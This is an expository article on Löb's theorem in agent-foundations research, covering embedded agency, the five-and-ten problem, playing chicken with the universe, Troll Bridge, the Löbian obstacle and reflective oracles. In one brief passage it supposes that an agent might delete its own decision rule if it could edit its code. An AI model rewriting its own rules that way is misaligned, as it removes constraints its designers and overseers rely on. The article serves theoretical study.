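# Self-reference in agent foundations: Löb's theorem and agents that reason about themselves

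## Löb's theorem and agents that are part of their own world

Agent foundations seeks a mathematical theory of what agents are and how they should reason, where an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Much of the work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Self-reference matters to the field because an agent in the real world is part of the world it reasons about, so a full account of that world has to include the agent. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Hugo Löb published in 1955, is about formal theories that can express statements about their own proofs. The theorem states that if such a theory proves "if P is provable, then P", then it also proves P.

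*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) made Löb's theorem, which is not obviously about agents, part of a wider argument that the usual theories of rational choice describe agents that could not exist inside any world.

### Alexei and Emmy

"Embedded Agency" begins with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. His brain is not in the game, so he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as an indivisible source of button presses.

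Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, or as Demski and Garrabrant put it, "Emmy is the universe poking itself." Her action is itself a fact about that environment, and she takes only one, so it is unclear what it means for her to pick the best of several. Her forecast for tomorrow also depends on what she does tomorrow, whereas Alexei can work out what the screen would show if he pressed left without considering which button he will press.

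AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, is a formal counterpart to Alexei. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, weights each program for such an environment by 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can carry out this calculation, so none of the computable environments AIXI considers can contain AIXI itself. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this type dualistic. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and change itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it.

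### Where self-reference enters the work

The work began as a series of posts, the first of which appeared on MIRI's blog on 29 October 2018. *Embedded World-Models* followed on 2 November without its present discussion of self-reference. Demski expanded the post to cover the subject on 10 November, when the illustrated version also gained fifteen slides. According to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page, an arXiv version came out in early 2019, and the two authors substantially revised all versions in August 2020. The 2020 revision introduced the label "action counterfactuals" but changed little more than a phrase in the passage on maps and self-reference, according to *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"*.

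Self-reference comes up in three sections of the work. Section 2.1 covers action counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if the agent took some action. An agent that can work out its own choice in advance has to evaluate actions it already knows it will not take. In this setting, Löb's theorem produces the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent reasoning about its own source code can take $5 when $10 is available.

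Section 3.2, "Self-reference", is about maps of a territory that contains the map. If someone has to map the final route of a road still under construction, and the builders will look at the map and deliberately build a different route, no map can be accurate. This problem has the same structure as the liar paradox ("This sentence is not true"), and it arises between any two players who each try to outguess the other.

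Section 4.1 concerns trust in future selves. A driver who plans the route to a new city leaves the individual turns of the wheel to their later self. An agent that expects to learn has to do this on a large scale, relying on a successor whose decisions it cannot predict in detail. Here Löb's theorem gives rise to the Löbian obstacle, which stops a consistent agent from proving that everything provable in its own theory is true. Before the posts appeared, Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied a logic-based agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. They found that one naive design would let the agent put off an important task forever.

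### Arithmetic about proofs

A formal theory consists of a fixed set of symbols, some axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The rules depend only on the shapes of the sentences, so a machine can check a proof line by line. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard example. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication, and induction, the principle that any property that holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, holds of every number.

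PA is a theory of numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to make it a theory of proofs as well, by giving every sentence and every proof a code number. The introductory essay *Strange Loops* explains the method with a toy system from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, whose strings use only the letters M, I and U. If M is written as 3, I as 1 and U as 0, the string MI becomes 31. One rule of the system lets a player add U to the end of any string that ends in I. In arithmetic, the player may multiply by 10 any number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 10, so 31 yields 310, the code for MIU. With one more symbol for line breaks, a whole derivation can be written as a single number and checked by calculation.

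The same coding works for PA's own proofs. For every sentence P, □P abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a PA proof of P". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes □P from PA ⊢ P, which English expresses in the same words. PA ⊢ P is a mathematician's statement, made from outside PA, that P has a proof in PA. □P is a sentence of arithmetic, and can appear as a line in a PA proof or as part of a longer sentence.

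Programs can also refer to themselves, using a technique called quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Here is an English version: *Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows this instruction writes it out in full. The instruction contains a template and a recipe for filling it in, rather than a complete copy of itself, which would need another copy inside it, and so on without end. A program can use the same technique to obtain its own source code and pass it to a subroutine, such as one that searches for proofs about what a program with that code will do. The University of Delaware's *Machine Self-Reference* page traces the idea for programs to the logician Stephen Kleene, and before him to Gödel's self-referential sentences.

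Quining lets an agent have all of its own source code, which is a much shorter description than a model that reproduces every detail of the agent as it runs. The slogan "An agent can't fit inside its own head," from MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, holds for the detailed model but not for the source code. Emmy may know exactly which program she is and still not have worked out what it will do.

In formal logic, "if A then B", written A → B, is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. This convention allows a general claim such as "if n is greater than 4, then n is greater than 2" to hold for every number, including 3 and 1, for which the first half is false. But it does not fit claims about what *would* happen. "If I step off this roof, I will float" is true in the logical sense for anyone who stays on the roof. An agent that uses → to judge actions it does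 not take can go wrong because every conditional of this kind about those actions is true, whatever result it predicts.

### The theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem for PA is this:

If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P exactly when it proves P. Someone who trusts PA would expect it to prove □P → P for every sentence P, since the conditional only means that if PA proves P, then P is true.

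The proof needs three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions.

- Necessitation: if PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A. A proof is a finite object, so PA can verify by calculation that its code number is the code of a proof.
- Distribution: PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). A proof of A → B and a proof of A combine into a proof of B, and PA can establish that they do.
- Internal necessitation: PA ⊢ □A → □□A. PA can prove, for each A, that any proof of A would give rise to a proof that A is provable.

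Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, counts a self-referential sentence as a fourth condition, one that treatments of the theorem sometimes leave out because arithmetic always supplies it. The construction resembles a quine. Let F(x) be the formula "if putting the number x into the blank of formula number x gives a provable sentence, then P", and let f be its code number. Putting f into the blank gives F(f), which is about the sentence that comes from putting f into formula number f. That sentence is F(f) itself. If we call it ψ, then ψ means "If this sentence is provable, then P", and PA proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → P.

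Now suppose that PA ⊢ □P → P.

1. PA ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → P). This is one direction of the equivalence for ψ.
2. PA ⊢ □(ψ → (□ψ → P)). Step 1 is a theorem, so by necessitation PA also proves that it is provable.
3. PA ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → P). By distribution, a proof of ψ would yield a proof of the conditional that ψ implies.
4. PA ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □P). Distribution again, this time across the inner conditional.
5. PA ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ. This is internal necessitation: if ψ has a proof, then so does □ψ.
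6. PA ⊢ □ψ → □P. Step 5 supplies the □□ψ that step 4 requires, so a proof of ψ would yield a proof of P.
7. PA ⊢ □ψ → P. Here the supposition comes in, carrying the argument from □P to P.
8. PA ⊢ ψ. Step 7 is the very conditional to which ψ is equivalent.
9. PA ⊢ □ψ. Necessitation, from step 8.
10. PA ⊢ P. Steps 7 and 9 together give P.

Steps 1 to 6 are valid for any P, true or false. The result depends on step 7, the inference in PA from "P is provable" to P. If this inference were available in PA for every P, PA would prove every sentence.

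Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to its own provability is provable. By the construction of H, PA ⊢ □H → H, so Löb's theorem gives PA ⊢ H.

### Gödel's second theorem as a special case

Let P be a contradiction, say 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the conditional □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is true exactly when PA does not prove 0 = 1, so it expresses "PA is consistent" in arithmetic. If PA proved this conditional, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that it is. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and Levine gives the same derivation in a footnote. With this choice of P, the sentence ψ becomes "This sentence is not provable", which Gödel used for his first theorem.

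The example also shows why □P and PA ⊢ P must be distinguished carefully. If PA is consistent, then □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is true when viewed from outside PA, even though 0 = 1 is false. So the *truth* of □P → P gives no reason to believe P. The theorem requires PA to prove the conditional, and a reader who forgets this can seem to derive anything. Demski and Garrabrant state the theorem in a form that PA can itself prove, □(□P → P) → □P, where the outer box on the left marks this requirement.

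Necessitation is easy to misread in a similar way. The rule is that if PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A. This does not make A → □A true for every A, because the implication is false when A is true but has no proof in PA, and Gödel's first theorem shows that such sentences exist.

### From proof to belief

The ten steps do not depend on reading □ as provability, so □P can also be read as "the agent believes P". The logician Raymond Smullyan pointed out this parallel between systems that prove sentences and reasoners who believe them, and Ahrenbach develops it. Necessitation then means that the agent believes every theorem of the logic. Distribution means that if it believes a conditional and its antecedent, it also believes the consequent. Internal necessitation means that it is aware of what it believes. If the agent can also entertain self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies to its beliefs,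 so for any P, if it believes "if I believe P, then P", it believes P.

The most common logic of belief, KD45, meets all three conditions and adds an axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that the conditions and this axiom are inconsistent once self-referential sentences are available, using the same argument as in the Gödel case. The agent believes the axiom, because it believes all theorems. The axiom is equivalent to "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, the agent therefore believes 0 = 1, which the axiom rules out.

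A defender of KD45 can reply that its language has no self-referential sentences, which is true of the bare logic. Ahrenbach answers that people form such sentences easily, and that game theorists routinely use one to define common knowledge (roughly, "P, and everybody knows this sentence"). That seems a fair answer for any logic meant to describe a reasoner as capable as a person. Necessitation is easier to reject, since no finite agent believes every theorem of a logic. An agent whose beliefs come in degrees, or lag behind what it could in principle prove, does not satisfy the three conditions as they stand, so the derivation does not apply to it without further argument.

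## The view that self-reference exposes a gap in decision theory

A decision theory usually tells an agent to work out what each available action would lead to and then take the one with the best result. Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody can yet say what the first step means for an embedded agent. If the agent can deduce its own choice in advance, supposing that it does anything else leads to a contradiction. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which the agent cares only about money.

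### The five-and-ten problem

The example consists of two programs, which can refer to each other's source code by quining.

- The universe, U, runs the agent and returns whatever the agent returns: 10 if the agent takes the 10, and 5 if it takes the 5.
- The agent, A, spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

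This agent seems sensible, since it takes the smaller bill only if it can prove that the smaller bill pays more. Surprisingly, such a proof can exist. Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The following argument establishes □P → P.

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find a proof of P.
3. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent returns 5.
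4. The universe then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
5. The agent does not return 10, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" has a false first half and is true in the logical sense.
6. Both halves of P hold, so P is true.

Each step of this argument follows from the source code of the two programs, so PA can prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

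This is a spurious proof. It contains no error, but its conclusion, "if A = 10 then U = 0", is true only because the agent, having proved it, does not take the 10. Thinking longer does not help the agent, because the proof remains valid. Spurious counterfactuals can also arise without proofs, when an agent avoids an action because it underestimates the action's value, and so never sees the evidence that would correct the estimate.

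Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs are a problem for agents of this kind. Vladimir Slepnev built an explicit example in 2012, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have committed itself to before it knew its circumstances.) Slepnev's agent receives a proof from a separate program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. That program looks only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that anything else yields at most 5. Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, so the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10. Checking that the proof is valid doesn't protect the agent, because the other program chooses which proof to look for.

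Fallenstein (2013) explained in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that the trouble comes from comparing actions. An agent that accepts any action it can prove will yield at least 7 needs a conditional only about the action it goes on to take. Because the agent does take that action, the conditional cannot be true merely because its first half is false. An agent that wants the best action also needs conditionals about the actions it doesn't take. So does an agent that keeps to a fallback action unless it can prove that another yields more. If the fallback is to take the 10, the agent can prove that taking the 10 would yield 1 and therefore abandon it. The proven conditional is then true because the agent does not take the 10.

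### Whether the agent would find the proof

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* raises an objection to step 2. "P is provable" means that a proof exists somewhere among infinitely many, but the agent's behaviour depends on which proofs its own search finds. The agent might run out of time, or it might first find a different proof that leads it to take the 10.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) deals with the time limit. Critch writes □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters" and follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem, counting the characters that each step adds. In the simplest case, Critch shows that if PA proves that □ₖP(k) → P(k) for every k, then PA proves P(k) for every k above some threshold. The result requires that proofs not grow too much when PA encodes and checks them, a condition Critch expects practical theorem-provers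 to meet easily.

Suppose the agent checks every proof of up to k characters, and let P(k) be the sentence P about this agent. If P(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the agent finds it, so step 2 holds and the rest of the argument still works. PA therefore proves P(k) for every large enough k. P(k) can be true only if the agent takes the 5, because an agent that took the 10 would receive 10, not 0.

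A more serious objection concerns the order in which the agent searches for proofs. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) considers an agent that keeps the first payoff it can prove for each action. This agent can derive the bad choice only if it knows that it would find a proof of "taking the 10 yields 0" before a proof of any other payoff for the 10. Without that requirement, the agent could prove in the same way that it takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent. Demski and Garrabrant's agent avoids the difficulty because it returns 5 whenever it finds a proof with x greater than y, whatever else it has found. They admit that they "slightly cheated" by building in this asymmetry. Their example still holds, but it does not extend to every proof-searching agent, because Löb's theorem makes the choice depend on details of the search that have nothing to do with money.

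### Attempts at repair

An agent without the asymmetry could search proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one that gives a payoff for each bill. In the simple universe it takes the 10, because the honest proof is very short. But if the universe performs a long calculation before paying out the 10, the honest proof has to follow that calculation, while the spurious one can skip it and stay about as short as before. Slepnev added that if the slow branch paid 0, the agent might make the right choice for a spurious reason.

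The problem also arises for agents that use probabilities. A Bayesian agent judges an action A by the probability of each outcome B given A, which is P(B and A) divided by P(A). If the agent is certain that it will not do A, this comes to 0/0. People often reply that no real agent is certain of its actions, because its hardware might fail. A small chance of failure makes the fraction well defined, but it does not make the answer reasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would be insane and would suffer for it in many other ways, so going right looks terrible. If this is why the agent goes left, its choice has nothing to do with where the paths lead. Doubt about the situation does not help much either, since an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem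 can still reason badly about that case.

With epsilon-exploration, the agent learns from experience instead of relying on these imagined failures. It occasionally takes each action, and over many rounds it learns that the $10 bill is worth $10. It must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is to make the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which action it will take.

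Exploration still gives the wrong answer when others can predict the agent. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer, who can read its source code, wants someone who would never steal. The interviewer may fail to foresee a random theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off theft, so the agent learns from exploration that stealing is profitable. But if it stole regularly, it would not get the job. Exploration measures the results of acting out of character, which can differ from the results of taking the same action regularly.

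For agents that rely on proofs, Vladimir Nesov suggested a rule known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before weighing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some particular action. If it finds one, it takes that action at once. A spurious proof that taking the 10 yields 0, combined with the easy proof that it yields 10, would prove that the agent does not take the 10. The agent would then take it, making PA's theorem false. So if PA proves only truths, the spurious proof cannot exist.

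Benson-Tilsen showed that one simple class of agents needs to play chicken or do something equivalent. These agents have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given sentence is provable. They try possible payoffs for each action in a known order and keep the first one they can prove. If an agent can prove that it will not take some action, it can prove every payoff for that action, so it keeps whichever payoff it tries first. The only order that guarantees the best result, whatever the true payoffs are, starts with the highest conceivable payoff for every action. If the agent could prove it would reject an action, it would then assign that action the highest payoff and take it, which has the same effect as playing chicken. Benson-Tilsen was dissatisfied with this solution because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could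 edit its code.

The rule may also miss indirect evidence, according to *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*. Suppose that an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose, and a brain scan shows that it will picture 5. Choosing 10 would then contradict something the agent can prove, so it can prove that choosing 10 leads to any payoff at all. An agent with a halting oracle would also prove "I will not choose 10", and the rule would apply. An agent with a limited search might stop before finding that proof.

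*A simple approach to 5-and-10* gets much the same protection without a separate rule. The agent credits each action with the highest payoff it can prove for that action. It could go wrong only by overrating the action it takes, and taking that action would refute the overestimate. The method needs a halting oracle, because nobody knows whether the problem returns when the proof search has a length limit. A related version in provability logic can run on an ordinary computer, but only for worlds simple enough to describe in that logic.

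### The cost of playing chicken

An agent that assigns each action its highest provable payoff also fails in another way. Abram Demski describes this failure in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. The agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. Crossing safely is worth 10 and wading is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, and the payoff will be −10. In the logical version, this means that the troll blows up the bridge only if PA is inconsistent. The agent can reason in PA as follows.

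1. Suppose that the agent crosses, and that PA proves "crossing yields −10".
2. The agent crosses only if PA also proves a better payoff for crossing.
3. From two different payoffs for crossing, PA can prove that the agent does not cross. But these proofs also lead the agent to cross, and PA can prove this too, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.

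So if PA proves "crossing yields −10", the statement is true, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove it. The agent therefore wades through the stream, although the bridge is safe as long as PA is consistent.

It may be reasonable for an agent that demands proof to stay off the bridge, since PA cannot prove its own consistency. Demski therefore gives a second version in which the agent weighs probabilities. This agent plays chicken by crossing whenever it assigns crossing a probability of zero, and the troll punishes only crossings made for that reason. The same kind of argument makes the agent certain that crossing would cause the explosion, so it does not weigh a small risk against a large gain. It refuses to cross even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in an explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing. Random exploration does not help if the troll also punishes crossings made to explore.

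One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do. Demski replied that a chess player who thinks "I would have to be insane to make that move, so I would play the rest of the game badly" may avoid a good move for no reason except that they avoid it. The player needs to work out where the move leads before calling it insane. This standard for evaluating actions seems right, but it does not supply a method, and Demski allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard. Agents that reason about themselves in logic need something like the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but the rule makes them vulnerable to the troll.

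### Cutting the agent out of the world

A more direct fix is to treat the action as an input. The agent removes from its model whatever determines its choice, puts "takes the 10" in its place, and works out what follows. Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, can do this with a graph of causes and effects. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the graph has to represent the agent's action as a single node, which can then be set to any value. This gives the right answer immediately in the five-and-ten problem.

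The difficulty is finding the node. If the world contains a second copy of Emmy's program, setting one copy's action while leaving the other alone means assuming that identical programs can give different outputs. Benson-Tilsen considered a similar shortcut, in which the agent asks how well other programs would do in its place, but set it aside because the aim was to understand agents that can recognise their own copies by deduction. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who describes a decision problem from outside has already divided the world into an agent and a hole where the agent goes, "which is most of the work!" An engineer who knows where the boundary lies can use this repair, but it doesn't help an agent that has to find the boundary itself.

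### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem causes a different problem when an agent has to rely on its own later decisions. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that gives up a safe default action only if it can prove, in some theory T, that another action is at least as good. The agent wants to hand over to a successor that works the same way and uses the same T. It cannot check the successor's decisions one by one, because the successor will meet new situations and find new proofs. It needs a general argument that the successor acts only on what T proves, and that what T proves is true. For the second part, T has to prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ the successor might act on, where □ now means "provable in T".

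By Löb's theorem, T then proves all of those sentences. If φ can be any sentence, T proves 0 = 1. Even if φ is restricted to sentences of the form "this action is at least as good as the default", T proves such a sentence for every action, however disastrous.

This is the Löbian obstacle, which prevents a consistent agent of this kind from approving even a successor with exactly its own code. The agent can still accept any particular proof it can inspect, so the obstacle concerns only proofs it has not yet seen.

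An agent can avoid this problem by giving each successor a weaker theory. Suppose T₀ is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and each later theory adds the assumption that the one before it is sound. An agent that uses T₇ can then trust a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can't justify another. Fallenstein and Soares also describe an infinite sequence of theories in which each one proves that the next is sound, but only for sentences that a computer could check one moment at a time, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world".

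It is also dangerous for an agent to trust its future selves too much. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed and does not mind when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice again. It reasons that its next self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so it is safe to wait. Every later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that uses plain ZFC from completing the argument for waiting, so that agent presses the button.

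A dissenting view is that the mistake lies in requiring an agent to prove that reasoning is sound before trusting it. No agent can prove this about its own reasoning, yet every agent relies on its reasoning whenever it acts. On this view, a definition of trust that rules out trusting oneself must be wrong, and soundness should be treated as a belief about how proofs relate to the world rather than as a theorem. An agent that accepts its own proofs on this basis has the same reason to accept the proofs of an equally strong successor.

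Those who consider the obstacle real answer that the belief has to enter the agent's decisions somehow. If it is added as an axiom, the stronger theory can prove that the old one can be trusted but can't prove the same of itself, so the obstacle recurs for the stronger theory. If the belief stays outside the theory, the agent no longer acts only on what it can prove, and someone has to specify the rule it follows instead. The dissent shows that the obstacle arises from a particular design and does not prove self-trust irrational, but it doesn't supply that rule.

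In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for such a rule among agents that maximise expected payoff, since Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning in the same way. They sketch a proof that an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that payoffs depend only on how the agent behaves, and that its separate decisions never get stuck in a pattern that is worse overall. They call the second assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming the trust they set out to explain.

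### What the puzzle is for

The example matters to Demski and Garrabrant because it is so easy. The agent knows everything about its world and only has to choose the larger bill, yet there is still no general account of how it should evaluate the bill it doesn't take. They write that their interest in agents that know their own actions does not come from a worry that future machines will get into trouble by inferring what they are about to do. They accept that there may be no objectively correct answer, and that counterfactuals may be something agents invent. But intelligent agents do *something* when they make decisions, and a theory of agency should describe it.

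People have no trouble choosing $10 over $5, even when they reason about themselves in strange ways. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 might say of taking the $5, "I'd have to be blind!" This prediction is absurd but harmless, because it counts against taking the worse bill. A formal agent can make an equally absurd prediction about taking the $10, and then it has no way to discover its mistake. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that people avoid this problem in some way that "we don't yet understand".

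## The view that probability can do what proof cannot: reflective oracles and logical induction

A proof-based agent either has found a proof of a sentence or has not. An agent that uses probabilities can also assign the sentence any probability between 0 and 1, which is enough to remove some paradoxes of self-reference.

In the road map example, the builders read the map in order to disprove it. If there are only two possible routes, they go south when the map shows north and north when it shows south. If the map instead gives a probability p that the road goes north, and the builders respond by going north with probability 1 − p, the map is accurate when p is one half.

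A probabilistic map can also be accurate for many other responses. Let f(p) be the actual chance of north when the map shows p, so that the map is accurate when f(p) = p. If f is continuous, meaning that small changes to the map change the builders' behavior only slightly, its graph must meet the line f(p) = p somewhere between 0 and 1. If the map can show only 0 or 1, f can swap the two, so that neither is accurate. Builders can still make every probabilistic map inaccurate by reacting abruptly, for example by always going north when p is below one half and always going south otherwise. The graph then jumps across the line without touching it. Reflective oracles and logical inductors, the two main tools of this approach, handle the jump in different ways.

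Rock-paper-scissors creates the same difficulty between two players. If Ann predicts that Bob will play rock, she plays paper. If Bob foresees this, he plays scissors, and Ann's prediction was wrong. In the game-theoretic solution, each player chooses each move with probability 1/3. Neither can then gain by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, game theory reaches this answer by separating the players from the rest of the world and treating them specially, whereas Emmy has to work out which parts of her world are players.

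### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) set out to make players an ordinary part of the environment. Their example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs with unlimited computing power and each other's source code, and each runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. A halting oracle does not help, because it can determine whether ordinary programs halt but not whether programs that consult a halting oracle do.

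A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult that same oracle. Each question names a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a probability p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle follows three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle always answers no.
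- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that such an oracle exists. It avoids contradiction even when a program queries it about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no.

1. Suppose the oracle always answers yes. The program always outputs 0, so its probability of outputting 1 is 0, and the oracle should have answered no.
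2. Suppose the oracle always answers no. The program always outputs 1, and the oracle should have answered yes.
3. Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability q. The program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below one half, 1 − q is above it, so the rules require the oracle always to answer yes, which contradicts q being below one half. A q above one half fails in the same way.
4. If q is exactly one half, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The rules then let the oracle answer at random, so a fair coin is consistent.

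The oracle can answer at random only when the probability equals the threshold, which is where the abrupt builders' response jumps. A program can still use the oracle to estimate another program's probability to any precision, by querying successive thresholds and halving the range each time. But it cannot determine whether the probability exactly equals a particular threshold, and this limit prevents the paradox.

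An agent can choose between two actions by asking the oracle one question. Let u₁ and u₀, both between 0 and 1, be the payoffs of actions 1 and 0, and let a program output 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, which is true exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff. In the five-and-ten problem, let action 1 be taking the 10, with a payoff of 1, and action 0 be taking the 5, with a payoff of 0.5. The program then outputs 1 with probability 0.75, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the 10.

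Fallenstein and colleagues use causal decision theory and give the agent a model that already treats its action as an input, so the oracle's treatment of self-reference does not contribute to this success.

The oracle does contribute something new when several agents interact. The model of each agent's world can contain the other agents, all consulting the same oracle, without an infinite loop. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, each agent plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. They also showed that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle, so in a game with several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play. The theory does not explain how separate agents would share an oracle in the first place.

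### The grain of truth problem

These agents know what game they are playing and which programs they face. Agents that have to learn these things need a prior, which gives a starting probability to each way the others might behave. If the prior gives the others' actual behaviour positive probability, it contains a "grain of truth", and a Bayesian player will learn to predict them. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the problem of finding such priors.

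The difficulty is that the other players are learning too. A player who works out the best response to every strategy in some collection can easily end up with a strategy outside that collection. When two AIXI agents meet, for example, neither one's hypotheses include an environment that contains AIXI.

Some small collections do work. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) describe one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. In each round of this game, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the collection cooperates until a chosen round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, some strategy in the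 collection is a best response. But the collection covers only this game and a very narrow range of behaviour. Including every possible strategy also fails, because there are too many for a prior to give each a positive probability.

In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein found a much larger collection, made up of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. It includes every computable strategy. It also includes the best responses, because a program can find them by asking the oracle to compare expected payoffs. However, according to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to the original problem. It concentrated on players who do not know the game and who use Thompson sampling, which means they draw one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true. Kalai and Lehrer had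 asked about players who maximise expected payoff.

Wyeth and colleagues supplied the missing proof. In a known game repeated forever, their Bayesian players come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. Thompson samplers, which draw hypotheses at random, do the same in unknown games. The random draws make a player try actions it would otherwise avoid, so this result depends on a form of exploration.

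They also showed that all of these strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to the right answer but can never determine how close they are. As another application, they built an agent that predicts its own actions and has consistent beliefs about its own policy.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) centres on agents that predict their own actions along with everything they observe. Each hypothesis an agent considers is a whole universe with the agent inside it. Reflective oracles provide the grain of truth. An agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to cooperate if it does, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues proved that these agents settle into behaviour that is close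 to the best by each agent's own beliefs. The proof does not rule out false beliefs about actions an agent never takes.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) puts self-reference to use in a predictor that mixes all the hypotheses a program with a reflective oracle can express, giving simpler ones more weight. The mixture is itself one of these hypotheses, so other hypotheses can use its forecasts. Suppose every even bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. The ordinary version of this predictor, without the oracle, can fail to learn this pattern. With the oracle, one hypothesis follows the rule for even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for odd bits. The predictor can do only a limited amount worse than any hypothesis in its mixture, so it must learn the rule. An agent smaller than its world needs this ability,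 since it can expect to understand only parts of what it sees.

### Logical omniscience

All of these agents need unlimited computing power, so they know every logical consequence of their beliefs. This property, logical omniscience, is built into ordinary probability theory, which requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, which is impossible for someone who has not calculated the digit.

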